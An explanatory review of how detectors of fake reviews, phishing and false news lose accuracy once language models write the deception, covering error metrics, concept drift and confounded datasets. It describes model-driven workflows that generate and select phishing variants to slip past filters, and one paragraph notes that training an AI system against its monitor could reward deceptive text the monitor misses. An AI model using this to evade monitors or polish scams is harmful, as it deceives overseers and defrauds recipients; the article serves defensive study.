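# How quickly detectors of deceptive text lose accuracy once language models write the deception

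## What a detector of deceptive text detects, and how its decay is measured

A detector of deceptive text is a program that reads a message and labels it deceptive or honest. Review sites use detectors to catch fake reviews, email providers to catch phishing, and social media companies to catch false news. Researchers trained most published detectors on text written by people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write all of this material, usually without the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that gave away many human fraudsters. A fixed detector, whose parameters and threshold stay the same after release, may therefore decay, meaning that it loses accuracy as the texts around it change. Estimates of decay vary widely, partly because some researchers test whether a detector can identify deception and others test whether it can identify machine-written text.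 They may also measure the loss over years, model releases or an attacker's attempts.

### Reviews, phishing and false news

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) presents a much-used example of a fake review alongside a genuine one, both full of praise for the same Chicago hotel. The genuine review mentions modern rooms and a location within walking distance of the sights. The fake opens with "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary" and continues with capitals and exclamation marks.

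The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, defines phishing as the use of fake emails, texts or calls to get people to share valuable information such as passwords and account numbers. *SoK*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) of phishing written with language models, analyzes a typical example: "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." The suspension is a pretext, "verify" names the action the sender wants, and the half-hour deadline adds pressure. The recipient can usually take that action through a link.

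To create false news, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, added or deleted the word "not" in a few places in New York Times articles. They left almost all the remaining text as the reporters wrote it. In one altered report on a Senate hearing, an exasperated senator insists that a federal law is not federal law.

The word "deceptive" fits some of these better than others. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what writers claim and what they believe, whatever the facts, so someone who thinks the sun circles the earth but writes the opposite to look educated is deceiving, even though the sentence is true. Fake reviews fit this definition well because they misreport an opinion. False news fits it badly. As *Data Augmentation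 for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) notes, an objective truth is available for news, and the labels in false-news datasets mostly record whether a story is false, even if its writer believed it. A score on false news therefore partly measures fact-checking, and there is no obvious reason why it should decay at the same rate as a score on fake reviews.

### How a detector learns, and from which cues

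A detector learns from texts already labelled deceptive or honest. Ott and colleagues paid online workers a dollar apiece for 400 invented hotel reviews and compared them with 400 TripAdvisor reviews that they took to be genuine. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, x, which in the simplest case are counts of every word and word pair. The learning algorithm then gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones. The detector computes the same sum for a new text and flags the text if the sum passes a threshold. In the hotel data, "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "my" pushed a review towards the deceptive label, while "bathroom", "floor", "small" and the dollar sign pushed it towards the honest one. Most newer detectors replace the word counts with a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text. They still learn any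 differences that separate the two sets of examples, whether or not those differences have to do with deception.

Researchers also drew up lists of cues by hand. For phishing, the list began with bad spelling and grammar, generic greetings and urgency. *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page* (2014) reports urgent subject lines such as "Your online Banking Account is Locked - ACT NOW!", and a quiz in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a dataset of synthetic company email, still teaches people to look for "Dear customer" and spelling errors. For fake reviews, the usual signs were exaggerated sentiment, superlatives and few concrete details, especially about space, because a writer who never saw the room can say little about things like the size of the bathroom.

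Velutharambath and colleagues list more cues from the psychology of lying, including shorter texts, simpler sentences, a smaller vocabulary, fewer words like "but" and "except", more hedging, more negative emotion, and fewer uses of "I", supposedly because liars want some distance from the lie. The fake hotel reviews contradict part of this list. They contained more "I" and less negative emotion than the honest reviews, which makes sense because their writers had to sound like delighted guests. Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that any of these cues carries over reliably from one dataset to another. Even the cues that do work probably won't all stop working equally quickly. A language model can remove spelling errors without weakening a scam, but it can't so easily remove the urgency from a scam that depends on the victim hurrying.

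### Deceptive, or only machine-written?

A deception detector labels a text as deceptive or honest, whoever wrote it, while an authorship detector labels a text as written by a person or by a language model, whether or not it is true. Both people and language models can write honest or deceptive text, so there are four combinations.

| | A person wrote it | A language model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
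| **Honest** | A guest's account of a real hotel stay. Neither detector should flag it. | An accurate restatement of an official storm warning. Only the authorship detector should flag it. |
| **Deceptive** | A paid worker's invented review. Only the deception detector should flag it. | A fluent email about a suspended account that was never suspended. Both detectors should flag it. |

A test that contains only honest human texts and deceptive machine texts cannot show whether a detector is detecting deception or machine writing, and such tests have been common. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, criticise much of the research on machine-written fake news for counting every machine-written article as fake. When they trained detectors on human-written real news and machine-written fake news, the detectors classified most human-written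 fake news as real, apparently because they had learned to recognise machine writing rather than falsehood. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked human readers about source and truth on separate scales, because a single real-or-fake question wrongly treats a model's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation.

Confusing machine authorship with deception can do harm outside the laboratory. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, study social media posts from disasters, where a genuine victim may well use a model to translate a plea for help or correct its grammar. A platform that rejected machine-written posts might suppress that plea, and it would let through a false rumour that a person had typed. On posts this short, the fourteen untuned detector set-ups that Zhou and Zhan tried were close to chance even at identifying authorship. The line between the table's two columns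 is not sharp either. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, find that researchers do not agree on which uses of AI in writing a detector should catch. They collected texts that people and models had written together, with the full history of edits, and found that detectors often do well under one definition of AI-generated text but poorly as general tools.

### Counting the errors

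Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly, is a poor measure of decay when deception is rare. Three other rates are more informative. Recall is the share of deceptive texts that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of honest texts that it flags as deceptive. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are deceptive.

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are deceptive and 9,000 are honest. At release, it catches 95% of the deceptive texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. After the deceivers change how they write, its recall is 70%, and it still wrongly flags 1% of the honest texts.

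| | At release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts caught | 950 | 700 |
| Deceptive texts missed | 50 | 300 |
| Honest texts wrongly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| Precision | 91.3% | 88.6% |
| MCC | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Six times as many deceptions get through, and accuracy slips by two and a half points. The 8,910 honest texts that the detector rightly leaves alone swamp everything else in the sum; a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. The last row shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which stays informative when one class is much larger than the other. Write TP for deceptive texts caught, FN for deceptive texts missed, FP for honest texts wrongly flagged and TN for honest texts left alone. Then

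MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the detector does no better than chance.

Recall alone can also mislead, because an operator can always restore it by lowering the threshold and flagging more honest mail. This usually does more harm than good. Fawcett observes in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on email filters in real use, that a missed spam message causes slight irritation, while the loss of a legitimate one may be critical.

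Precision has a different weakness in that it depends on how common deception is. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOK*, a survey of phishing research, that a big company may handle millions of legitimate emails a day and only tens or hundreds of attacks. Given a million honest emails and 100 attacks, the detector above, in its release state, would catch 95 attacks and wrongly flag 10,000 honest emails. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, even though the detector is no worse than before. Large changes in the mix are also common. Fawcett calculated that spam's daily share of one user's mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Recall at a stated false positive rate is therefore the better measure of decay, since neither figure changes merely because the mix of honest and deceptive texts has changed.

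### What drifts

Detectors decay because of what statisticians call concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a change over time in P(x, y), the joint probability of the inputs x (here the features of a text) and the label y (deceptive or honest). Because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), the change can come from P(x), which describes what kinds of text appear, or from P(y|x), the probability that a text with given features is deceptive.

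When language models polish scams, P(x) changes, as more of the demands for passwords are fluent and fewer are clumsy. If the detector's features capture the demand itself, P(y|x) can stay the same, because a fluent demand for a password is as likely to be a scam as a clumsy one. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the name "pure covariate drift" for this. A fixed detector may still fail, because its training data contained too few fluent scams for it to learn much about them.

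A detector that relies on surface features has a worse problem, because for those features polishing shifts P(y|x) too. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 deceptive texts in the example above contained spelling errors, as did 900 of the 9,000 honest ones. A text with errors was then deceptive 47% of the time, and a text without errors 2.4% of the time. If language models correct the deceptive texts until only 100 still contain errors, texts with and without errors are both deceptive 10% of the time, the same rate as in the whole set, so spelling errors no longer help the detector.

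When honest writers start using AI, the change that matters most is in P(y|x). Smooth, slightly generic prose might once have been decent evidence of a bulk scam, but once half the office drafts with a chatbot, the same prose comes mostly from colleagues. P(x) changes too, because such prose becomes more common. Recall depends only on the deceptive texts and the false positive rate only on the honest ones. With a fixed detector, honest adoption can therefore greatly increase false alarms while recall stays the same, and polished scams can lower recall without adding false alarms. A study that tracks only one of these rates can miss one kind of decay.

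### Three clocks

Much of the older work measures decay in calendar time. *SpamDam* (2024) trained filters for spam text messages on data from different spans of years and measured their recall on later spam. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained phishing detectors on data from 2016 and tested them on data from 2019, 2021 and 2024, though these detectors classified web addresses, not the wording of messages. Measuring decay by calendar time does not separate its causes. Fawcett describes a surge of spam in April 2003 advertising playing cards that showed Iraq's "most wanted". The campaign soon died down, and most of the words specific to it lost all predictive power, a loss that did not depend on spammers trying to evade filters.

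For machine-written deception, it is better to measure decay across model generations, by training a detector on texts from one language model and testing it on texts from the next. Loth and colleagues state that classifiers trained on one generation "degrade rapidly on the next", but they take this from earlier work, and their own experiment tested only people. A generation also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, because a developer may release several models in a year, and a fraudster may keep using an old one that is free and works well enough.

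When an attacker adapts the text to what the detector catches, the detector's decay is most naturally measured in attempts. Das and colleagues note that supervised learning works well when new data resemble the training data, and an adaptive attacker tries to make them differ. Fawcett describes how spammers went from subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" to spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and junk code inside words as filters began to catch the simpler tricks, a process that took years. Chen and colleagues describe automated workflows in which a language model generates variants of a phishing email, evaluates them and keeps the stronger ones for further rounds. Such a workflow might make a hundred attempts in an afternoon.

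Many experiments with language models don't measure change over time. In a matched rewriting test, researchers give a detector the same messages before and after a model rewrites them, so that only the wording changes. The drop in recall between the two versions measures the effect of the rewriting. To learn how long real deceivers take to start rewriting their messages with models, or how many do, researchers need dated samples of the messages that people actually receive.

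## Four views of how long a fixed detector lasts

Few researchers have samples of real deception with known dates, so claims about how long a fixed detector lasts rest largely on argument. Some people think detection from wording is failing permanently, and others think the loss is limited and repairable. Email-security firms, and some academics who work with them, think wording was the wrong evidence to begin with. A fourth, more sceptical view is that most published drops in accuracy don't measure decay. The people who hold these views mostly study different kinds of deception and rarely respond to one another, and few state every premise their conclusion needs.

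### Wording-based detection is failing

A detector that reads only the text must rely on differences between deceptive and honest writing. A language model easily removes many of the known differences, and it can also imitate honest writing, flaws included. If it does this well enough, the two kinds of text become too similar for either the old detector or a replacement trained on the same features to separate.

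Suppose that the features of deceptive and honest texts come to have exactly the same distribution, and let D be the set of texts that a detector flags. Then P(x in D | deceptive) = P(x in D | honest), so recall equals the false positive rate for any D. A detector that caught 70% of fake reviews would also flag 70% of honest ones. If the distributions still differ somewhat, no detector, retrained or not, can have a recall that exceeds its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts.

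Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, make this case for product reviews. Neither people nor seven language models were noticeably better than chance at telling a model's reviews from customers' own. They conclude that "review systems everywhere are now susceptible to mechanised fraud" unless sites verify purchases. They also point out that published advice on spotting fakes can be used as a list of patterns for a model to avoid. Honest customers may also draft their reviews with a chatbot, which makes real and fake reviews more alike. Meng and colleagues expect little help from watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that a developer can build into a model's text, because these don't work on text as short as a review.

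For email, Wei Hao comes closest to this view. Hao, lead author of a large study of malicious messages by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, says that the polish "makes spam harder to detect" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

The weak premise is that the imitation is good enough. Meng and colleagues counted any review written by a model as fake, so their readers were judging authorship rather than deception. Neither the people nor the models had trained on labelled examples from that generator, so their failure doesn't show how much a trained deception detector could still find.

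### The loss is limited and repairable

Optimists point out that when a language model removes the old cues, it leaves new ones. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to produce training examples in bulk. A scam must still ask its victim for something, and a capable reader can notice the request even in a well-written email.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of the argument in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. Their detectors caught machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, which they attributed to "distinct linguistic patterns inherent to LLM outputs". The same detectors tended to label true stories as fake when a model had paraphrased them, and Su and colleagues treated this as a fault to fix by adding such paraphrases to the training data. Similar reasoning appears in *Data Augmentation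 for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, where synthetic reviews modelled on spammers' fakes keep the style of those fakes and are therefore useful as extra training data.

The patterns in model-written text may also appear in code. Microsoft (2025) describes a phishing campaign whose attachment contained verbose, over-engineered code, and argues that such artifacts "can become new detection signals themselves". Its evidence that a model wrote the code is an assessment by its own model, Security Copilot. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports no significant difference in urgency between machine-written and human-written malicious emails, which suggests that models have polished the wording without changing how much the emails pressure the victim.

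Language models can also detect deceptive text. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a study of phishing tailored to individual targets, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2024 score 381 emails for suspicion and counted scores above 50% as flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the 363 malicious emails, including all 301 that language models had written, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the machine-written emails aimed at real people, as well as two legitimate emails.

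Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to establish a false positive rate. No false alarms in 18 emails is compatible with a true rate of about 15%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms a day at a company that receives a million honest emails a day. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening at $3 to $9 per thousand emails, so that company would also pay $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Claude's explanations often mentioned the sender's address, so its success did not come only from reading the wording. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka, 2025) also reports that models detect phishing well without special training, but that the results are sensitive to whether the models see metadata (information about a message other than its text). The models had trouble telling spam from valid mail.

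The optimists tend to understate how much their case depends on updating the detector. Su and colleagues included machine-written fake news in the training data, and a fixed detector gets no such update. Their argument suggests that a detector can stay accurate for a long time if someone maintains it, but gives little reason to expect this of a fixed detector unless it is a strong general model from the start.

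### Wording was the wrong evidence

A fraudster needs an account or domain to send an email from, and usually a link, an attachment or a bank account to complete the fraud. Rewriting the message changes none of these. If they are also harder to fake than prose, a detector that relies on them should lose little accuracy when language models write the emails.

In *Dispelling the Generative AI fear*, Kumar and Allen, writing for Cloudflare, an internet company that sells email security, separate properties of an email that an attacker can easily change, such as the body text, from those that an attacker cannot, such as the age of the sender's domain. Their example is a fluent email sent in the name of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. It came from a newly registered domain that didn't match the firm's and had no established correspondence with the recipient. They write that language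 models "cannot establish a business relationship with a company". Wording still mattered, because Cloudflare's system also detected an urgent tone combined with an invoice.

Microsoft makes the same argument about the campaign with the odd code. The attackers sent the emails from a hijacked small-business account and hid the real targets in the blind-copy field. The attachment was an image file disguised as a PDF, and it led to a domain already linked to phishing. Microsoft says such signals are "largely unaffected" by who or what wrote the code.

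Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study with Barracuda, holds a milder version of this view. Cidon told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that AI spam was no cause for concern so long as it remained text, and worried more about cheap voice cloning. In Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (2026), Cidon explains that models trained on "email copy and metadata together" can spot phishing. Cidon expects the same principle to work for calls, where a detector could check the number as well as the words. But Cidon concedes that polished text probably helped criminals get past spam filters, which would mean that wording did matter to the filters in use.

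The companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Cloudflare and Microsoft sell detectors that use these signals, and Barracuda, which also sells email protection, recommends a "multilayered" product. None of the three supports its argument with a recall or false positive rate, and a campaign that Microsoft blocked is not evidence about the ones it missed.

Other evidence is also easier to fake than the argument requires. By Kumar and Allen's own count, 80% of business email compromise attacks involving $10,000 or more used compromised accounts. (In this kind of fraud, the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or data.) These messages pass most checks on the sender because the address is genuine. Defenders may get another chance to detect the fraud, since in three-quarters of those cases the attackers moved the conversation to a newly registered domain. But Heiding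 and colleagues estimate that replacing domains blocked by spam filters costs only about one cent per email, compared with four cents for running the language model.

Toth and colleagues list sender reputation and metadata among the features that degrade when models rephrase an email. They take this claim from earlier work, but rephrasing alone doesn't change who sent the message, so it is hard to see why these features would degrade.

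### Most published drops do not measure decay

A researcher can blame a drop in accuracy on language models only if everything else is held constant. Many comparisons instead use human-written texts from one collection and machine-written texts from another, and the two may differ in date, length, topic and labelling method. Detectors can fail on a new collection even when people wrote all of it.

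Suppose a detector catches 90% of the phishing in an old collection of human-written emails and 60% in a new collection of machine-written ones, but only 65% of the human-written emails that the model rewrote to produce the new collection. Then the rewriting accounts for five points of the thirty-point drop, and the change of collection accounts for the other twenty-five. Without the 65% figure, the whole drop could be mistaken for the effect of language models.

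Chen and colleagues found in their benchmark that nine of ten phishing detectors scored worse on machine-written collections, but they warn that the overall difference "does not isolate LLM authorship from dataset shift". They add that undisclosed training data and mistaken labels may have affected the scores, and that their findings "do not imply that LLM-generated phishing is uniformly harder to detect".

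Fake-review detection had a version of this problem before chatbots. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* reports that earlier research found substantial differences between fakes commissioned from online workers and those written by spammers. A detector trained on commissioned fakes may therefore do badly on spammers' fakes even if it hasn't decayed.

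Comparing texts from different sources can also make machine-written deception look easier to catch than it is. In the test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude caught 100% of the machine-written phishing emails and 81% of the ordinary ones, but the ordinary emails came from a 2007 dataset, a university security team and one author's inbox. Those figures therefore don't show that a fraudster would do better without a language model.

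This view is about measurement and is compatible with any of the other three. It doesn't imply that the real effect is zero. When Chen and colleagues held the source messages constant, the rewriting method still changed which ones the detectors caught.

### Where the views part

The table sets out seven disputed points and the view that each answer would favour.

| Disputed point | If yes | If no |
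|---|---|---|
| Did deceptive wording ever carry a reliable signal? | Wording is failing, or the loss is repairable | Wording was the wrong evidence, or the early scores reflected quirks of the datasets |
| Does AI authorship itself cause the loss? | Wording is failing | Published drops don't measure decay |
| Does the loss arrive within months? | Wording is failing | The loss is repairable |
| Do attackers adapt to what the detector catches? | Wording is failing | The loss is repairable, since models' habits stay in place |
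| Does retraining keep up? | The loss is repairable | Wording is failing, or was the wrong evidence |
| Does evidence other than wording last? | Wording was the wrong evidence | The trouble extends beyond wording, and only maintenance can help |
| Do the findings apply to AI systems? | Wording is failing, because the weakness lies in text itself | Published drops reflect particular datasets and attackers |

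Suppose a detector loses d points of recall each time attackers change their texts, attackers do this every I days, and defenders need L days to collect new examples and retrain. If retraining fully restores the detector and I is at least as long as L, the average loss is d × L/I. With a 25-point drop and a ten-day delay, the detector loses five points on average if attackers change their texts every fifty days. If they do so every ten days, the average loss is the full 25 points, because retraining finishes just as the texts change again. A fixed detector is never retrained, so its lifetime depends on how large the losses are and when they occur.

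Barracuda reports that attackers appear to test different wordings to see which get past defences, and Heiding and colleagues list rapid testing at scale as one of the attackers' advantages. But attackers can produce many variants without learning from what the filter blocks. Chen and colleagues find it unclear whether automated workflows evade detectors any better than a single well-written attempt, because researchers have rarely compared the two.

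Monitors are detectors that check an AI system's own outputs, reasoning or internal activity. The system's operator can often log its actions as well as its words, which is similar to the evidence that Cloudflare and Microsoft recommend for email. There may also be no outside fraudster probing the monitor for weaknesses. However, developers who train a system against its monitor could accidentally have much the same effect, because the training would reward any deceptive text the monitor missed.

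## Whether fake reviews ever had a reliable signal to lose

Measuring how much language models have weakened fake-review detection requires a baseline accuracy, and the usual one is about 90%. It comes from Ott and colleagues, whose best classifier correctly labelled 89.8% of their 800 hotel reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. If some of that accuracy came from cues unrelated to deception, a detector could lose it without lies becoming harder to catch.

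### Paid writers on one side, TripAdvisor on the other

Ott and colleagues compared honest and fake reviews that were matched in length and each praised one of the same 20 Chicago hotels. They always tested the classifier on hotels that were absent from its training data. Using only counts of single words, it reached 88.4% accuracy. Using 80 word categories from psychology, such as negative emotion and references to space, it reached 76.8%. Three students who read 160 of the reviews scored between 53% and 62%, and none caught more than 36% of the fakes.

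Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the fake reviews, while the honest ones came from TripAdvisor. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the two groups of writers apart, without learning anything about lying. This weakness is the data-origin confound. Because a text's source varies with its honesty, a high score can't show which of the two the classifier detected.

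The two groups of writers differed in several ways besides honesty. The workers had at most 30 minutes, a hotel's name and website, and instructions to imagine that they worked in its marketing department. The TripAdvisor users had chosen to write, and all of them had reviewed before. Ott and colleagues had removed 1,607 reviews by first-time authors because such reviews are more likely to be spam.

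Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier on an enlarged version of the collection, with 1,600 reviews. Its F1 was 0.88. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and runs from 0 to 1.) The strongest sign of a fake was the word "Chicago", which wouldn't help detect fake reviews of a hotel in Houston. Qu and colleagues suggest that fakers like to write out a hotel's full name, including the city. People who have never stayed at a hotel may really have this habit, but these fakers may equally have used the full name because a researcher had just shown them the hotel's name and website. The hotel data can't distinguish between these explanations.

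### Smartphone reviews that pull the two apart

For *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) built a collection of reviews in which honesty and source vary separately. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to review smartphones. Owners reviewed the phone they liked most and the one they liked least, and were randomly assigned to give either their real opinion or its opposite. Other participants invented reviews of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phone up online but not paste text.

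Soldner and colleagues then added Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible to the same phones and star ratings. After filtering, they had 4,168 reviews: 1,361 by owners and 723 by non-owners on Prolific, and 2,084 from Amazon. They trained the same type of classifier on different pairs of these groups, with equal numbers of reviews on each side so that guessing would score 50%.

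| Fake reviews from | Honest reviews from | What differs | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific owners | Prolific owners | Truthfulness | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Prolific non-owners | Prolific owners | Truthfulness and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Prolific owners | Amazon buyers | Truthfulness and data origin | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Prolific non-owners | Amazon buyers | All three | 88.1% | 87.8% |

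The last row has the same design as the hotel study and nearly the same score. Telling honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews was about as easy as the task in the third row. Among honest positive reviews, Prolific writers used "smartphone" and "camera" more than Amazon customers did. The same two words were among the leading signs of a fake when the Prolific reviews were the fake ones.

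Soldner and colleagues estimate that ownership and data origin together inflate accuracy by roughly 25% to 46% in relative terms. For positive reviews, accuracy rises from 60.3% to 88.1%, which is 28 percentage points, or 46% of the lower score.

The top row may slightly understate detectors' accuracy, because an owner who lies about a phone can still supply true details, whereas many paid fakers have never touched the product. The second row is a better guide for those fakers, since their lack of experience with the product is part of what makes their reviews fake. Soldner and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "verified" Amazon reviews may be fake, since sellers give away products in return for praise. That could distort the bottom two rows, but the top two contain no Amazon reviews.

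Newer models do not close the gap. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) trained three neural networks on each collection. The networks scored 86% to 90% on the hotel reviews and 70% to 73% on the phone reviews that differed only in truthfulness. Two larger language models, tuned on the phone reviews, reached about 73.5%. Some of the difference between the collections may come from their subjects, hotels and phones, rather than from the source of the reviews.

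However, when Miah and colleagues tested language models with no training examples, the order reversed, with three models scoring 49% to 59% on the hotel reviews and 57% to 64% on the phone reviews. A model that sees one review at a time, without labels, cannot learn which source goes with which answer, so it gains nothing from the confound. If the hotel fakes were simply worse lies, they would probably be easier to detect for the models given no examples as well as for the trained networks.

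A score of 90% is also high for deception detection in general. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 trained models, whose average accuracy was 74.4%.

### How far a detector could fall

With equal numbers of fake and honest reviews, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest reviews left alone. Rearranged, that gives

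recall − false positive rate = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The difference between recall and the false positive rate is about 80 percentage points for the hotel classifier. For Soldner's phone reviews, it is 21 to 40 points when only truthfulness differs, and 32 to 48 points when the fakers have also never owned the phone. Better lies can lower recall by no more than this difference, because recall equals the false positive rate once fakes and honest reviews are indistinguishable. Going by the phone data, a detector that responded only to lying would lose 21 to 48 points of recall. A reported loss of 80 points therefore probably includes the loss of some signal other than lying.

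Suppose a researcher runs the hotel classifier on fake reviews by ChatGPT and honest reviews from a new website, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 55%. The test changed both who wrote the fakes and where the honest reviews came from. If truthfulness alone never allowed more than 65% accuracy, better lies account for about ten points of the drop, and the loss of the source cue accounts for the other 25. This estimate is rough because figures for phones may not hold for hotels, and the two effects may not simply add.

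The confound can also hide decay. If ChatGPT's prose resembles that of paid workers, with frequent mentions of luxury and vacations, the classifier will keep flagging it, and its score would hold up even if it could no longer tell an honest review from a deceptive one by the same kind of writer.

Even before ChatGPT, a detector with 65% accuracy was not much use to a review site. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study that found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. If 1,000 of 10,000 reviews are fake, a detector that is right 65% of the time about both kinds catches 650 fakes and wrongly flags 3,150 honest reviews, so about five flags in six are mistakes. A site that wanted to delete fakes would already have needed other evidence, such as purchase records or links between reviewers.

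### Readers and models without training

Researchers began testing people on machine-written reviews before ChatGPT appeared. Meng and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues in which people struggled to spot generated reviews and a trained model did well. Those reviews came from GPT-2, an early and fairly clumsy language model. In *The Turing Test of Online Reviews*, Kovács (2024) tested people on reviews written by GPT-4. Meng and colleagues list that study among those in which consumers often couldn't tell generated reviews from human ones, and also cite it for the warning that detectors may fail when the generator is unknown.

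Their own experiment used a later model, OpenAI's o1, and prompts that asked for typing errors, slang and uneven length. In the test, 288 UK adults judged 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 generated ones. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They identified 35.8% of the generated reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the genuine ones, so the reviews they flagged were only slightly more likely to be generated than the ones they didn't.

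Seven language models did no better on the same 50 reviews, and the best scored 50.0%. On average they caught 9% of the generated reviews, ranging from none for Grok-3, which labelled every review real, to 30.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, identified one of them in 75 judgements.

The seven models did slightly worse than chance. On average, they flagged about 17% of the genuine reviews as fake, nearly twice the rate for the generated ones. Length probably explains part of this, because the models tended to label longer reviews as real, and the generated reviews averaged 66 words against 36 for the genuine ones. The test used only 25 generated reviews, from one model and one set of prompts, so a repeat could easily give different rates.

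Human readers were already poor at spotting fake reviews in 2011, when Ott's three students caught between 19% and 36% of fakes written by people. Near-chance accuracy among readers is therefore not evidence of a decline. The students were also trying to detect lies, not machine authorship.

Untrained models, like people, tend to judge what they read as true, and the tendency is often stronger in models. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier tests in which chatbots judged nearly every statement to be true, even when prompted to be suspicious. Qu and colleagues found a milder version on the human-written hotel reviews. Without training, four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were 55% to 67% accurate and caught only 19% to 48% of the fakes. When they did flag a review, they were right 68% to 86% of the time, so they were not just guessing, but they flagged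 too few. Giving them a description of the patterns that separate fake from honest hotel reviews raised their accuracy by only two to five points.

### What training adds

Authorship detectors trained on examples do far better than Meng's judges. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, generated 78,724 reviews of local businesses with six language models, using 50 prompts and 117 tones of voice. To make the reviews harder to detect, they asked for emotional language and, in part of the collection, grammatical mistakes. A neural network trained on these and on human-written Google reviews scored an F1 of 99.98% on other reviews from the same collection.

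With many labelled examples, a learning algorithm can find differences that no reader would think to look for and set a threshold to suit them. In this collection, the generated reviews had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, and on one measure of variety the two averages were about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify 80% of the reviews correctly using that measure alone, and a trained network can combine many such measures. An untrained judge doesn't know that vocabulary matters, whether more or less variety is suspicious, or where the threshold should be.

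The detector may have learned something narrow. On RAID, an outside benchmark of machine-written text, its F1 fell to 40.6% on film reviews, 35.6% on news and 30.4% on Reddit posts. Yet it scored between 99.4% and 100% on reviews from three language models absent from its training data, including reviews of health apps. Those reviews came from the same prompt templates. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the kind of text seems to matter more than the model that wrote it, but they acknowledge that the detector may have relied on traces left by their prompts.

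Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025) warn in *Can You Really Trust That Review?* that detectors trained on a few generators and a few kinds of product adapt poorly to others. Schäfer's figures complicate this common worry about new models. They suggest that changing the generator can be nearly harmless if the prompts stay the same, though a fraudster can change a prompt in seconds without waiting for a new model. They also suggest that a detector can fail badly when prompts, subject and generator all change together.

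Neither experiment measures how much accuracy an older deception detector loses. Meng's untrained models had no earlier score for comparison. Schäfer's detector learned from machine-written text from the start, so it is a new authorship detector, and its failure on RAID also concerns authorship. Many of its "fake" reviews weren't clearly false. Schäfer and colleagues had the language models work from summaries of genuine reviews, so a complaint about an unresponsive car dealership could describe a customer's real experience, and it would be reasonable for a deception detector to accept it.

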